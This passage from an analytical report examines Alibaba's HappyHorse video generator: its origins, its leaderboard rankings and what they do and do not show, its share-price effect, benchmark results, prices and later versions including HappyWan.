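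字母榜精选 gives much the same career history but is unreliable on HappyHorse itself. It repeats specifications that belonged to daVinci-MagiHuman, and it spends one of its three sections arguing that an open model had beaten closed ones, although HappyHorse was not open.

DoNews calls Zhang the father of Kling, which may give him too much credit. According to Leiphone, Gai decided to pursue video in late 2023, found chips for early experiments while computing power was short, and committed the team to a single design, the diffusion Transformer, after the 2024 Spring Festival. Zhang led the work of building it.

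Leiphone emphasizes that HappyHorse came out only five months after Zhang returned to Alibaba, when new teams in the industry typically need at least 18 months to produce a demonstration. The comparison is a little unfair because Zhang was already experienced and the lab may have been working on video before he arrived. Alibaba also had years of experience with Wan, though it is unclear how much of that work the HappyHorse team used.

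A video generator is useful to a shopping company because its merchants need product videos. As 字母榜精选 points out, making a 30-second video means finding a location, hiring models, arranging the lighting, editing the footage and recording a voice-over. Large brands can afford this, but small shops often can't. Leiphone's industry sources thought HappyHorse could make money by selling simple, cheap clips to the tens of millions of merchants on Alibaba's sites.

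Whatever the lab planned to sell, it had built a general video generator. HappyHorse didn't reach first place by making product videos, and the prompts circulating in April included a child with a hula hoop and a cat looking into a toaster.

### Two video teams in one company

Alibaba had released Wan 2.7 only days before HappyHorse appeared. Ding noted that the company had not previously said publicly that several of its teams were working on AI creative tools at the same time. Outsiders who knew about the release therefore had a reason to rule Alibaba out, because it seemed to have just released its best video model.

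Wan's modest ranking was another reason. Few people expected Alibaba to win a large share of the video market, according to Wallstreetcn, and 字母榜精选 reported that many had thought HappyHorse was more likely to come from a start-up.

The people involved make the result less surprising. Leiphone points out that former Alibaba employees led two of HappyHorse's strongest Chinese competitors. Gai ran Kling, and Zhou Chang, formerly Qwen's technical lead, oversaw the ByteDance work that included Seedance. Alibaba had trained many people who could build such models but had lost several of the best to its rivals, including Zhang, who later returned.

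Observers disagreed about why Alibaba had two teams. Wallstreetcn saw a deliberate division of labour, in which Tongyi did the basic research and Zheng's team built models closer to what customers needed. It rejected the label "horse racing", a Chinese business term for setting teams against each other on the same task. By July, DoNews was using that label, arguing that the two teams had similar aims and overlapping resources.

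Later events fit DoNews' view better. On 8 June, Alibaba merged the Tongyi business unit and the Future Living Lab into Token Foundry, a new unit directly under Wu, according to Taibo's *Alibaba's Big Model Organizational Structure Upgrade* (2026). Zheng brought HappyHorse and HappyOyster with him. DoNews then reported that on 16 July the Wan team had become part of Zhang's lab. Its source was a WeChat post, so this step is less certain. If the report is right, the newcomers took over Alibaba's established video team about three months after HappyHorse's debut. Alibaba would have had little reason to combine the two teams so soon if it had wanted them to serve different purposes.

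### How much HappyHorse moved Alibaba's shares

Alibaba's shares rose as much as 8% on Wednesday 8 April, the figure Ding reported, but seem to have closed 6.75% higher in Hong Kong. Invezz dates the 6.75% gain only to "earlier in the week", but Wednesday was the first trading day after a five-day break, and *Hong Kong stocks surge following news of Middle East ceasefire agreement* (Lin, 2026) also put Alibaba's rise that day at more than 6%.

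Most of the gain probably came from a market-wide rally rather than from HappyHorse. The United States and Iran had just agreed to a two-week ceasefire. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks the 30 largest technology companies listed in Hong Kong, gained 5.22%, according to Xinhua's *HK stocks advance on return from break, tech index surges 5.22%* (2026).

| Date | Alibaba in Hong Kong | Hang Seng Index | Hang Seng Tech Index |
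|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 April | +6.75% | +3.09% | +5.22% |
| Thursday 9 April | – | −0.54% | about −2% |
| Friday 10 April | +2.12% | +0.55% | – |

RTHK's *HK stocks pull back in face of jitters over ceasefire* (2026) is the source for Thursday's figures, and Radiocor's *Hong Kong share prices closed higher as Middle East diplomacy lift sentiment* (2026) is the source for the Hang Seng's gain on Friday.

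The technology index rose 5.22% on Wednesday, and Alibaba gained about 1.5 percentage points more. HappyHorse may account for some of that difference, but so may other company news, such as Wu's reorganisation of Tongyi the same day, and all of it could be chance. Other technology shares differed from the index by much more, with the delivery company Meituan up 10.28% and the chipmaker SMIC up 10.10%. Lin reports that Xiaomi, one of the companies people had wrongly suspected of making HappyHorse, also gained more than 6%, but the ceasefire is a likelier reason for most of its rise too.

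Friday is a slightly better test of the news's effect on Alibaba's shares, because the company claimed the model that day and the market was calmer. The shares beat the Hang Seng by about 1.6 points, but technology was one of the sectors leading the market, so the gap with other technology companies was probably smaller. Wallstreetcn wrote that the share price "turned green", apparently meaning it moved into positive territory, once the model's owner was known. A rise straight after the news would be the best evidence of an effect, but Wallstreetcn gave no times or prices.

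HappyHorse may well have added a percentage point or two to Alibaba's share price over the week. The daily figures don't prove that it had any effect, but they do show that it didn't cause the whole 8% gain.

Ding reported that Thomas Chong, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote in a note that week that Happy Horse "is a success" for Alibaba. His judgement was reasonable, because the model ranked about 20 places higher than Alibaba's Wan ever had. The model was not yet a commercial success, because Alibaba hadn't started selling access to it.

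## What first place showed and what it did not

On 8 April, voters preferred HappyHorse's silent text-to-video clips to those of every other model on the leaderboard. The scores in *Happy Horse 1.0* imply that HappyHorse would win about 62% of votes against second-placed Seedance 2.0 and 65% against third-placed SkyReels V4. These figures are averages over all prompts, so HappyHorse could still have been worse than a rival at some subjects. Neither sampling error nor a lucky choice among private versions can explain leads of that size. In June, HappyHorse still led Seedance by 84 points.

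HappyHorse's lead in silent image-to-video didn't last as well. On 11 April it had 1414 points, 57 more than Seedance. By 24 August, Artificial Analysis had Seedance in third place with 1337, and HappyHorse was not in the top five. Fifth place had 1325 points, so unless Artificial Analysis had removed HappyHorse-1.0 from the list, its score had fallen by at least 89 points while Seedance's fell by 20. New competitors don't normally put a model behind a rival it used to beat, but new clips, prompts or voters could have done so. The April result in image-to-video was less stable than its narrow confidence interval suggested.

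### Whether the prompts favoured HappyHorse

The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported that portraits and talking heads made up more than 60% of the samples in the arena. If HappyHorse was unusually good at generating people, that mix would have exaggerated its lead. But Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have published the mix of prompts it used in April, so the 60% figure has no known basis.

The concern itself is reasonable. In its current methodology, Artificial Analysis acknowledges that one model may be best at human performance and lip movement while another is best at animation or on-screen text. Only two of the ten abilities it currently tests, human anatomy and dialogue with lip sync, are mainly about people.

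Even if the 60% figure is correct, the prompt mix alone is unlikely to explain first place. Suppose HappyHorse and Seedance were equally good at everything except portraits. HappyHorse would then have needed about 69% of the votes on portraits to reach 62% overall. In a test with only 20% portraits, it would still have won 54%, a lead of about 27 points instead of 82.

Seedance would win that second test only if HappyHorse were worse than Seedance at most other subjects. HappyHorse would have had to get about 73% of the votes on portraits in April and less than 45% on everything else. There is no evidence of such a large difference. The prompts that Machine Heart published depend more on movement and contact than on faces, but there are too few to establish the mix of subjects. HappyHorse's later results on robot videos are more useful evidence because those prompts were about moving objects.

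### Whether higher resolution helped

Artificial Analysis listed ByteDance's model as "Dreamina Seedance 2.0 720p" but gave no resolution in HappyHorse's name. The released version of HappyHorse can produce 720p or 1080p video, according to Cloudflare's manual, *HappyHorse 1.0 T2V (Alibaba)*, but it is unclear which size voters saw in April. If they saw 1080p, HappyHorse's clips could have looked sharper, because a 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame. At least some clips in silent image-to-video were probably smaller than 1080p, since Artificial Analysis hadn't yet switched to 1080p there in late October.

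Artificial Analysis tested Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 at both resolutions, which gives a rough idea of how much resolution matters. Artificial Analysis's text-to-video scores below are from 16 June, and its image-to-video scores are from 24 August.

| Model and category | 1080p (Pro) | 720p (Standard) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0, text-to-video with sound | 1093 | 1087 | 6 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni, text-to-video with sound | 1099 | 1081 | 18 |
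| Kling 3.0, image-to-video with sound | 1072 | 1066 | 6 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni, image-to-video with sound | 1060 | 1048 | 12 |

The average difference is about 10 points, and resolution accounts for even less of it if Kuaishou's Pro and Standard versions also differ in other ways, as they may. But all four comparisons include sound, and voters may notice sharpness more without it. The effect of resolution would still have to be about eight times as large to explain HappyHorse's 82-point lead over Seedance on 8 April.

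HappyHorse also beat models that had no resolution disadvantage. In June it led the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 by 107 points in silent text-to-video. Seedance, at 720p, led the same Kling model by 23 points. Higher resolution may have added to HappyHorse's lead, but it probably didn't decide first place.

### Why the lead disappeared with sound

HappyHorse's lead over Seedance disappeared when the videos had sound because Seedance did much better against every other model, while HappyHorse did about as well as it had without sound. The June text-to-video scores show this most clearly. The table shows each model's lead over three rivals. Unlike the scores themselves, leads over the same rival can be compared across categories.

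| Rival | HappyHorse's lead, silent | HappyHorse's lead, with sound | Seedance's lead, silent | Seedance's lead, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 107 | 118 | 23 | 118 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) | 125 | 112 | 41 | 112 |
| grok-imagine-video | 124 | 133 | 40 | 133 |

When sound was included, HappyHorse's leads changed by no more than 13 points, while Seedance's grew by 71 to 95. Voters would choose Seedance over Kling 3.0 about 53% of the time without sound and 66% of the time with it.

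The most likely explanation is that Seedance had the best sound, which made up for HappyHorse's better picture. The votes can't prove this, because each voter judged the whole clip. Artificial Analysis now uses separate sets of prompts for silent clips and clips with sound. If it also did so in the spring, the prompts for clips with sound may have suited Seedance better. A model may also produce a different picture when it has to generate sound at the same time.

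HappyHorse's sound was probably not poor. If it had been much worse than Kling's, HappyHorse's lead over Kling should have shrunk. A press release promoting the site happy-horse.art (ACCESS Newswire, 2026) described HappyHorse as prioritising picture quality and other models as focusing on audio synchronisation. But the June scores don't suggest that HappyHorse sacrificed much sound quality.

HappyHorse's large lead in silent video had limited relevance for a customer making videos with dialogue, because Seedance was about as likely as HappyHorse to produce the clip viewers preferred.

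### What nobody outside could test

Outsiders couldn't run HappyHorse in April, so they couldn't measure its speed, cost or reliability. WaveSpeed pointed out that Elo scores don't account for large batches of clips, API outages or delays under heavy load. Arena voters see only finished clips, so a model that takes ten minutes per clip can score as well as one that takes thirty seconds.

An average share of votes also doesn't show how much a model's quality varies. A model could win 60% of its contests by being slightly better nearly every time, or by making excellent clips most of the time and unusable ones the rest. The second kind is more expensive to use because customers have to pay for new attempts when clips fail. If only one clip in three is usable, each usable clip costs three times the listed price on average.

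First place also didn't show how well the model makes long clips. The released model makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds in five aspect ratios, including the vertical format common on phones. Even Artificial Analysis' current tests, which use 10-second horizontal clips, don't cover the longest clips or vertical video.

Nobody outside Alibaba could check whether the model it later sold was exactly the one it had entered in the arena. A weaker released version could explain HappyHorse's fall in the silent image-to-video category, but so could a change in prompts or voters.

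### The other large arena

On 12 May, Arena.AI ranked ByteDance's Seedance first for text-to-video, with 1457 points (±9) from 22,185 votes, ahead of Alibaba's ATH group with 1435 (±9) from 6,266 (Arena, 2026). The 22-point gap is larger than the combined margin of about ±13, so Seedance's lead was probably real, but it was small. Voters would choose Seedance over the ATH group's model only about 53% of the time.

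Seedance had led from the start of the comparison. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gave preliminary scores of 1460 for Seedance and 1444 for HappyHorse in text-to-video, and 1454 and 1444 in image-to-video.

Arena has one text-to-video ranking, not separate ones for silent clips and clips with sound. Its result is much closer to Artificial Analysis's tie with sound than to HappyHorse's 84-point lead without it. If Arena's voters heard the clips, the two arenas' results for these models mostly agree. If they didn't, the results differ greatly, most likely because the prompts or voters differed.

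The two arenas' rankings differed more for other companies. OpenAI's best model was fourth on Arena in May but ninth in Artificial Analysis' June ranking with sound. Google's best was 63 points behind HappyHorse on Arena and 117 behind on Artificial Analysis. But HappyHorse and Seedance were well ahead of the rest on both, so HappyHorse's place in the top two is much more secure than its first place.

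### A test on robot videos

*ROBOJUDGE* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ranked 17 video generators on a very different task. Each model received a picture of a robot arm or human hand and an instruction, such as packing an object, and had to generate a video of the task. Robotics researchers want such videos to help robots plan, so besides looking realistic, the videos have to show the arm or hand gripping the right object and finishing the job.

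An AI judge, RoboJudge-9B, scored the videos from 1 to 5 on two measures. Physical adherence covers whether the hand keeps its shape, objects stay put and contact looks real. Instruction alignment covers whether the correct hand moves the correct object and completes the task. The table shows the overall leader and some of the better-known models.

| Model | Physical adherence | Instruction alignment | Average |
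|---|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse | 3.821 | 4.313 | 4.067 |
| Wan 2.6 Flash | 3.827 | 4.027 | 3.927 |
| Vidu Q3 | 3.480 | 3.940 | 3.710 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 3.580 | 3.780 | 3.680 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 3.220 | 3.060 | 3.140 |

HappyHorse ranked first overall because it followed instructions so well. It ranked third for physical adherence, behind Wan 2.6 Flash and LingBot Video. LingBot scored 3.960 for physical adherence but 2.640 for following instructions. The movements in its videos were plausible, but they often didn't accomplish the task.

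The researchers built the judge by training an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 12,000 videos with scores that people had checked. They then trained it with a reward for each score that exactly matched the human one. On 800 other videos, its scores had a correlation of 0.719 with people's (1 would be perfect) and matched them exactly 47% of the time. It was better at judging whether a task was complete (0.775) than whether the physics was right (0.645).

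This is good evidence that HappyHorse could do more than portraits, but weak evidence that it was the best model. Ma and colleagues didn't test Seedance 2.0 or Kling 3.0, and they didn't say which version of HappyHorse they used. The ranking rests on only 50 prompts, and HappyHorse led Wan 2.6 Flash by 0.14 points. If scores for individual clips have a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error on that lead is roughly ±0.4, or somewhat less because every model got the same prompts.

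The judge's training set also included 231 videos from HappyHorse, but this gave the model no special advantage, because the set covered 14 of the 17 models. Qwen is an Alibaba model, and Alibaba's generators took the first two places, but favouritism is unlikely to be the reason, since Alibaba's Wan 2.2 came second to last.

### A science test of version 1.1

*Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared Seedance 2.0 directly with HappyHorse 1.1, not the 1.0 version ranked in April. According to Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 T2V*, Alibaba's newer model has better visual quality and follows instructions more closely than 1.0. The *Sci-VBench* results therefore can't confirm or overturn the April ranking.

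The test uses prompts that describe a scientific process without stating the outcome. In one prompt, someone taps a seated person just below the knee with a rubber hammer, and the video has to show the leg kicking. Experts scored clips from 16 models on 150 prompts like this, using written criteria for each one.

| Expert rating, out of 5 | HappyHorse 1.1 | Seedance 2.0 | Gemini Omni Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
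| Visual quality | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| Consistency in space and time | 2.85 | 2.32 | 2.53 |
| Following the prompt | 3.09 | 3.01 | 3.37 |
| Scientific correctness | 2.57 | 2.68 | 3.06 |
| Average | 3.06 | 2.94 | 3.18 |

HappyHorse 1.1 was second overall, behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash. Nearly all of its lead over Seedance came from consistency: objects and scenes stayed more stable as the clip went on. Seedance was slightly better at getting the science right. An automatic judge gave HappyHorse 3.15 and Seedance 3.14.

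Both models made 15-second clips at 720p, and their scores for visual quality were practically the same. This is compatible with HappyHorse's large lead in the arena for silent video, because scoring clips one at a time on a five-point scale can miss small differences that people notice when they compare two clips directly. If version 1.0 had similar strengths, steadier movement may have helped it in the arena more than sharper images did.

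The experts may have been able to tell which clips were HappyHorse's, because those clips carried a watermark. Zhang and colleagues had switched it off in their requests, but it appeared anyway. Arena scores don't show faults like this, and people could find them only once they had API access.

In MechVerse, which tested gears and hinges and cited an unofficial HappyHorse site, people rated HappyHorse just below HunyuanVideo 1.5. That result looks odd beside the other two tests. HappyHorse beat HunyuanVideo 1.5 by 0.93 points in the robot test, and version 1.1 beat it by 0.72 in the science test. HappyHorse may be particularly weak at gears and hinges, or MechVerse's clips may have come from a different model.

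### Claims made for the model

Some companies claimed much more than the votes supported. Atlas Cloud's *HappyHorse-1.0 Takes First Place, API Coming Soon* said the model had led all four Artificial Analysis categories by a wide margin and would be fully open-source. The ACCESS Newswire release compared the model's frames to a $10 million Hollywood production.

| Claim | Made by | Verdict | Evidence |
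|---|---|---|---|
| Voters preferred its silent clips to every listed rival's in April | Artificial Analysis' rankings | Supported | Its leads were well outside the margin of error |
| It led four categories by a wide margin | Atlas Cloud | Contradicted | It was nearly tied with Seedance in both categories with sound |
| It would be fully open-source | Atlas Cloud | Contradicted | Arena listed it as proprietary in May, and Artificial Analysis did not list it as open in August |
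| It was the first open-source model to generate picture and sound together | Atlas Cloud | Contradicted | It wasn't open, and Lightricks' open LTX-2 already did this |
| It makes a 1080p clip in about 38 seconds | Unofficial HappyHorse sites | Untested in April | The figure matches daVinci-MagiHuman's, and outsiders couldn't time HappyHorse |
| Its frames have the polish of a $10 million film | ACCESS Newswire | Untested | Arena voters compared it only with other AI models |

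## Public release and later rankings

Alibaba began selling access to HappyHorse-1.0 on 27 April 2026, three days earlier than Machine Heart expected. *Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0*, a blog post on a software vendor's site, attributes this launch date to Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio. People could also use the model in Alibaba's Qwen app and on an official HappyHorse website, which hadn't existed when Alibaba claimed the model as its own. Other companies, including fal and WaveSpeed, sold access through their own APIs.

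Some ranking sites still showed the model as unavailable weeks later. In mid-May, Reka's *Where models stand* listed it with "no public API yet", and on 16 June Artificial Analysis still had "Coming soon" in place of a price. Those entries may have been out of date, or Alibaba may have restricted access at first.

### What the released model does

HappyHorse-1.0 makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds at 720p or 1080p. Cloudflare, which offers the model to developers, accepts prompts of up to 2,500 characters and five aspect ratios, from widescreen (16:9) to vertical (9:16). Developers can also set a seed, a number that fixes the random noise a clip starts from. Repeating a request with the same seed should give the same clip or a very similar one, so developers can see how changing the prompt affects the result.

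Alibaba sells four functions under the HappyHorse name, including image-to-video (Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.0 I2V*), the use of reference images in the newer version (Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 R2V*), and editing (the reseller APIYI, 2026).

| Function | What the user supplies |
|---|---|
| Text-to-video | A prompt |
| Image-to-video | A starting image, with an optional prompt |
| Reference-to-video (version 1.1) | One to nine images of characters or scenes, and a prompt |
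| Video editing (version 1.0) | An existing video and up to five reference images |

Reference images show the model what people and places look like, and the prompt describes what happens to them. The images don't appear as the first frame. In Cloudflare's example, a person from one image meets a person from another in a city from a third. This is useful for advertising, where the same product or actor has to appear in many scenes.

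*Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0* reports that a clip usually takes one to five minutes to make, though some of that time may be queueing. Unofficial sites had claimed 38 seconds.

### Prices

At 720p, HappyHorse-1.0 cost less than half the $0.30 a second that outside providers charged for Seedance 2.0 in April. The 1080p price varied more by seller. Atlas Cloud's *HappyHorse 1.0 API Pricing* compares several resellers, and Cloudflare gives prices for version 1.1, which Alibaba released in June.

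| Seller | Version | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second | 15-second clip at 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.0 | $0.14 | $0.24 | $3.60 |
| fal, WaveSpeed and Atlas Cloud | 1.0 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $4.20 |
| Cloudflare | 1.1 | $0.14 | $0.18 | $2.70 |

OpenRouter added version 1.0 on 24 June, with prices starting at $0.0988 a second. The Qwen app gave casual users ten free credits a day, enough for 720p clips of up to ten seconds, and charged for longer or higher-resolution ones.

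According to APIYI, HappyHorse uses the same API address as Alibaba's Wan models, so developers whose software already works with Wan can switch by changing only the model's name.

### No downloadable weights

Alibaba doesn't appear to have released HappyHorse's weights or promised to do so. Unofficial sites did promise a release. For example, *#1 on Artificial Analysis Video Leaderboard*, on happyhorseguide.pages.dev, said the weights and code would be public, "following Alibaba's Qwen open-source tradition".

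The prediction was reasonable, since anyone can download Wan 2.1 and 2.2, but by April Alibaba was moving away from open releases. Another unofficial site, happy-horsehk.pages.dev, relayed a report that HappyHorse would stay closed for now. It pointed out that Alibaba, which had previously closed only its strongest Max models, had also kept Wan 2.7 and two recent Qwen models closed since the end of March.

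Artificial Analysis marks open models on its leaderboards, and on 24 August it listed HappyHorse-1.0 and 1.1 without that mark. Neither model was in its *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* ranking on 25 November, which included six models from MiniMax, Pika and Lightricks. Their absence is weaker evidence that they are not open, because Artificial Analysis may not have tested HappyHorse for the new version of the ranking.

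People who wanted to run a strong model themselves soon had other choices. In August, the open model MiniMax H3 had 1184 points in image-to-video with sound and HappyHorse-1.0 had 1084, so voters would choose MiniMax H3's clip over HappyHorse-1.0's about 64% of the time. MAGI-2 Preview, another open model, had 1100. It came from Sand.ai, the startup whose daVinci-MagiHuman specifications the HappyHorse copycats had used in April.

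### Version 1.1

Alibaba released HappyHorse 1.1 on Monday 22 June, eight weeks after the first version went on sale. 华尔街见闻's *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型HappyHorse 1.1* lists improvements in movement, subject consistency, instruction following, picture quality and sound. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils HappyHorse 1.1 video generation model* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched a competition for video creators at the same time, offering winners commercial deals worth up to one million yuan ($147,000).

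Voters slightly preferred version 1.1 to version 1.0. In image-to-video with sound, version 1.1 had 1106 points on 24 August, 22 more than version 1.0. Both scores had a margin of ±7, so the difference was probably real, but a model with that lead would win about 53% of votes between the two. The lower price may have mattered more to customers. At 1080p, version 1.1 cost a quarter less than Alibaba had charged for 1.0.

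### How long HappyHorse-1.0 stayed first

HappyHorse-1.0 kept its lead in silent text-to-video for at least ten weeks. In Reka's mid-May table, it had 1368 points and Seedance 2.0 had 1271. By 16 June its lead had shrunk from 97 points to 84, still a wide margin. In the ranking with sound, both models had 1211 points that day, but Artificial Analysis named Seedance as the leader.

The table shows when HappyHorse-1.0 was last known to be first in each category, and which model is next known to have led. The lead may have changed before the dates in the last column.

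| Category | HappyHorse-1.0 last known to be first | Next known leader |
|---|---|---|
| Silent text-to-video | 16 June | Unclear |
| Silent image-to-video | Later in April | Gemini Omni Flash, by 24 August |
| Text-to-video with sound | Later in April | Seedance 2.0, level on points on 16 June |
| Image-to-video with sound | About 9 April | Seedance 2.0, on 10 April |

The "later in April" entries come from *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, which put HappyHorse first in every category except image-to-video with sound.

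Google's Gemini Omni Flash then overtook both HappyHorse and Seedance in text-to-video with sound. Atlas Cloud gives it 1243 points on 6 August, five more than MiniMax H3. A day later, invideo's *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026) put its lead at three points, with Seedance third. Google launched the model for consumers on 19 May and opened it to developers six weeks later, according to The Batch's *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*. The model wasn't in Artificial Analysis' ranking on 16 June, so it probably took first place in July or the first days of August.

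It is less clear whether Google's Gemini Omni Flash also beat HappyHorse in silent text-to-video. HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points in that category in June. Gemini Omni Flash led Seedance by 28 points in silent image-to-video in August, and if its lead over Seedance was similar in silent text-to-video, HappyHorse could have stayed first through the summer.

### The fall in image-to-video

HappyHorse-1.0's score in image-to-video with sound fell much further than new competition can easily explain, while the scores of two rivals that had been near it in the spring hardly changed.

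| Model | Later in April | 24 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1182 | 1191 | +9 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 1168 | 1084 | −84 |
| SkyReels V4 | 1091 | 1084 | −7 |

Voters would have chosen Seedance over HappyHorse about 52% of the time in April and 65% by August. HappyHorse's score in silent image-to-video had fallen by a similar amount or more.

A general change in voters or prompts should have moved the other two scores as well, unless it happened to hurt only HappyHorse. More likely, Artificial Analysis replaced HappyHorse's clips. It listed the model's price as "Coming soon" in June and as $13.20 a minute in August, so it may have switched in between from the private version Alibaba had supplied to the public API. If so, either the public version made worse image-to-video clips than the one that had reached first place, or the new clips happened to be worse than its usual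 output.

There is no direct evidence of a switch. Artificial Analysis could settle the question by publishing the dates of the clips.

### The ranking in October

By 26 October, HappyHorse 1.1 ranked tenth in image-to-video with sound and version 1.0 ranked twelfth. These are the latest known rankings for both versions. Artificial Analysis had changed who votes and the fixed point of its scoring scale since August, so the scores below can't be compared with the earlier ones. Prices are per minute of video.

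| Place | Model | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1140 | $4.80 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1138 | $2.55 |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1138 | $34.12 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 | $9.12 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1127 | $12.00 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1125 | $5.76 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1121 | $22.45 |
| 8 | FLUX 3 | 1086 | $17.40 |
| 9 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1067 | $15.00 |
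| 10 | HappyHorse 1.1 | 1061 | $10.80 |
| 12 | HappyHorse-1.0 | 1042 | $14.40 |

In August, version 1.1 had been fifth, behind Seedance 2.0, MiniMax H3, Gemini Omni Flash and grok-imagine-video-1.5. It fell to tenth because six models that had not been in the August ranking entered above it. The net fall was five places because one of the six, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, replaced the original Gemini Omni Flash. No model that had been below version 1.1 moved ahead of it. Its deficit to Seedance 2.0 shrank from 85 points to 60, though the change in voters may explain part of that.

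HappyHorse also no longer had a clear price advantage. Four of the models ranked above version 1.1 were cheaper, although at least two of them produced lower-resolution video.

The leaders in text-to-video had also changed. Machine Heart reported that Utopai X, from an American film company, was second in Artificial Analysis' ranking in late September, with 1150 points. It was the highest-placed American model, so Google had lost first place by then.

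### Wan 3.0 and HappyWan

Alibaba also made Wan 3.0, which was in fifth place. It came out in August, makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts PDF and PowerPoint files as well as text and images, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's Wan3.0 generates AI videos up to 30 seconds long* (2026). In October it was 66 points ahead of HappyHorse 1.1, which means voters would prefer its clips about 59% of the time. The Wan line had looked like Alibaba's weaker effort in spring, but by August even Wan 2.7, released days before HappyHorse's debut, was level with HappyHorse-1.0 in image-to-video with sound, with 1085 points to 1084.

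Alibaba combined the HappyHorse and Wan names on 8 December, when it released HappyWan. The model generates clips of up to 45 seconds in one go and accepts up to 70 reference inputs, according to 凤凰网's *阿里发布视频大模型HappyWan* (2026). Seedance 2.0 accepted 15 in the spring, and HappyHorse 1.1 takes nine images. Users can also change one section of a clip, or one element of the picture, without regenerating the rest.

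HappyWan's longer limit of 45 seconds could be useful for stories and advertisements. Making a scene that long with HappyHorse requires joining at least three clips, and a character's face or clothes may change at each join. HappyWan's launch coverage called the limit a world first. It was at least unusually long, since clips of 15 to 30 seconds had become standard by November, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

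| Resolution | Price per second | 45-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| 480p | 0.3 yuan | 13.5 yuan |
| 720p | 0.6 yuan | 27 yuan |
| 1080p | 1.2 yuan | 54 yuan |

At June's exchange rate, HappyWan costs about $0.18 a second at 1080p, the same as HappyHorse 1.1, and a full-length clip costs about $8. Alibaba offers HappyWan on its own website, in the Qwen app and on several other platforms, according to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (2026).

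HappyWan's name suggests that it is meant to succeed both HappyHorse and Wan, which would fit DoNews' report that Alibaba put the Wan team under Zhang Di in July. But Alibaba called HappyWan only a "new generation" video model, and the launch reports don't mention Alibaba withdrawing either older line.

HappyWan had no known Video Arena score at launch. A score would not measure how well its main new feature works, because Artificial Analysis currently tests 10-second clips.
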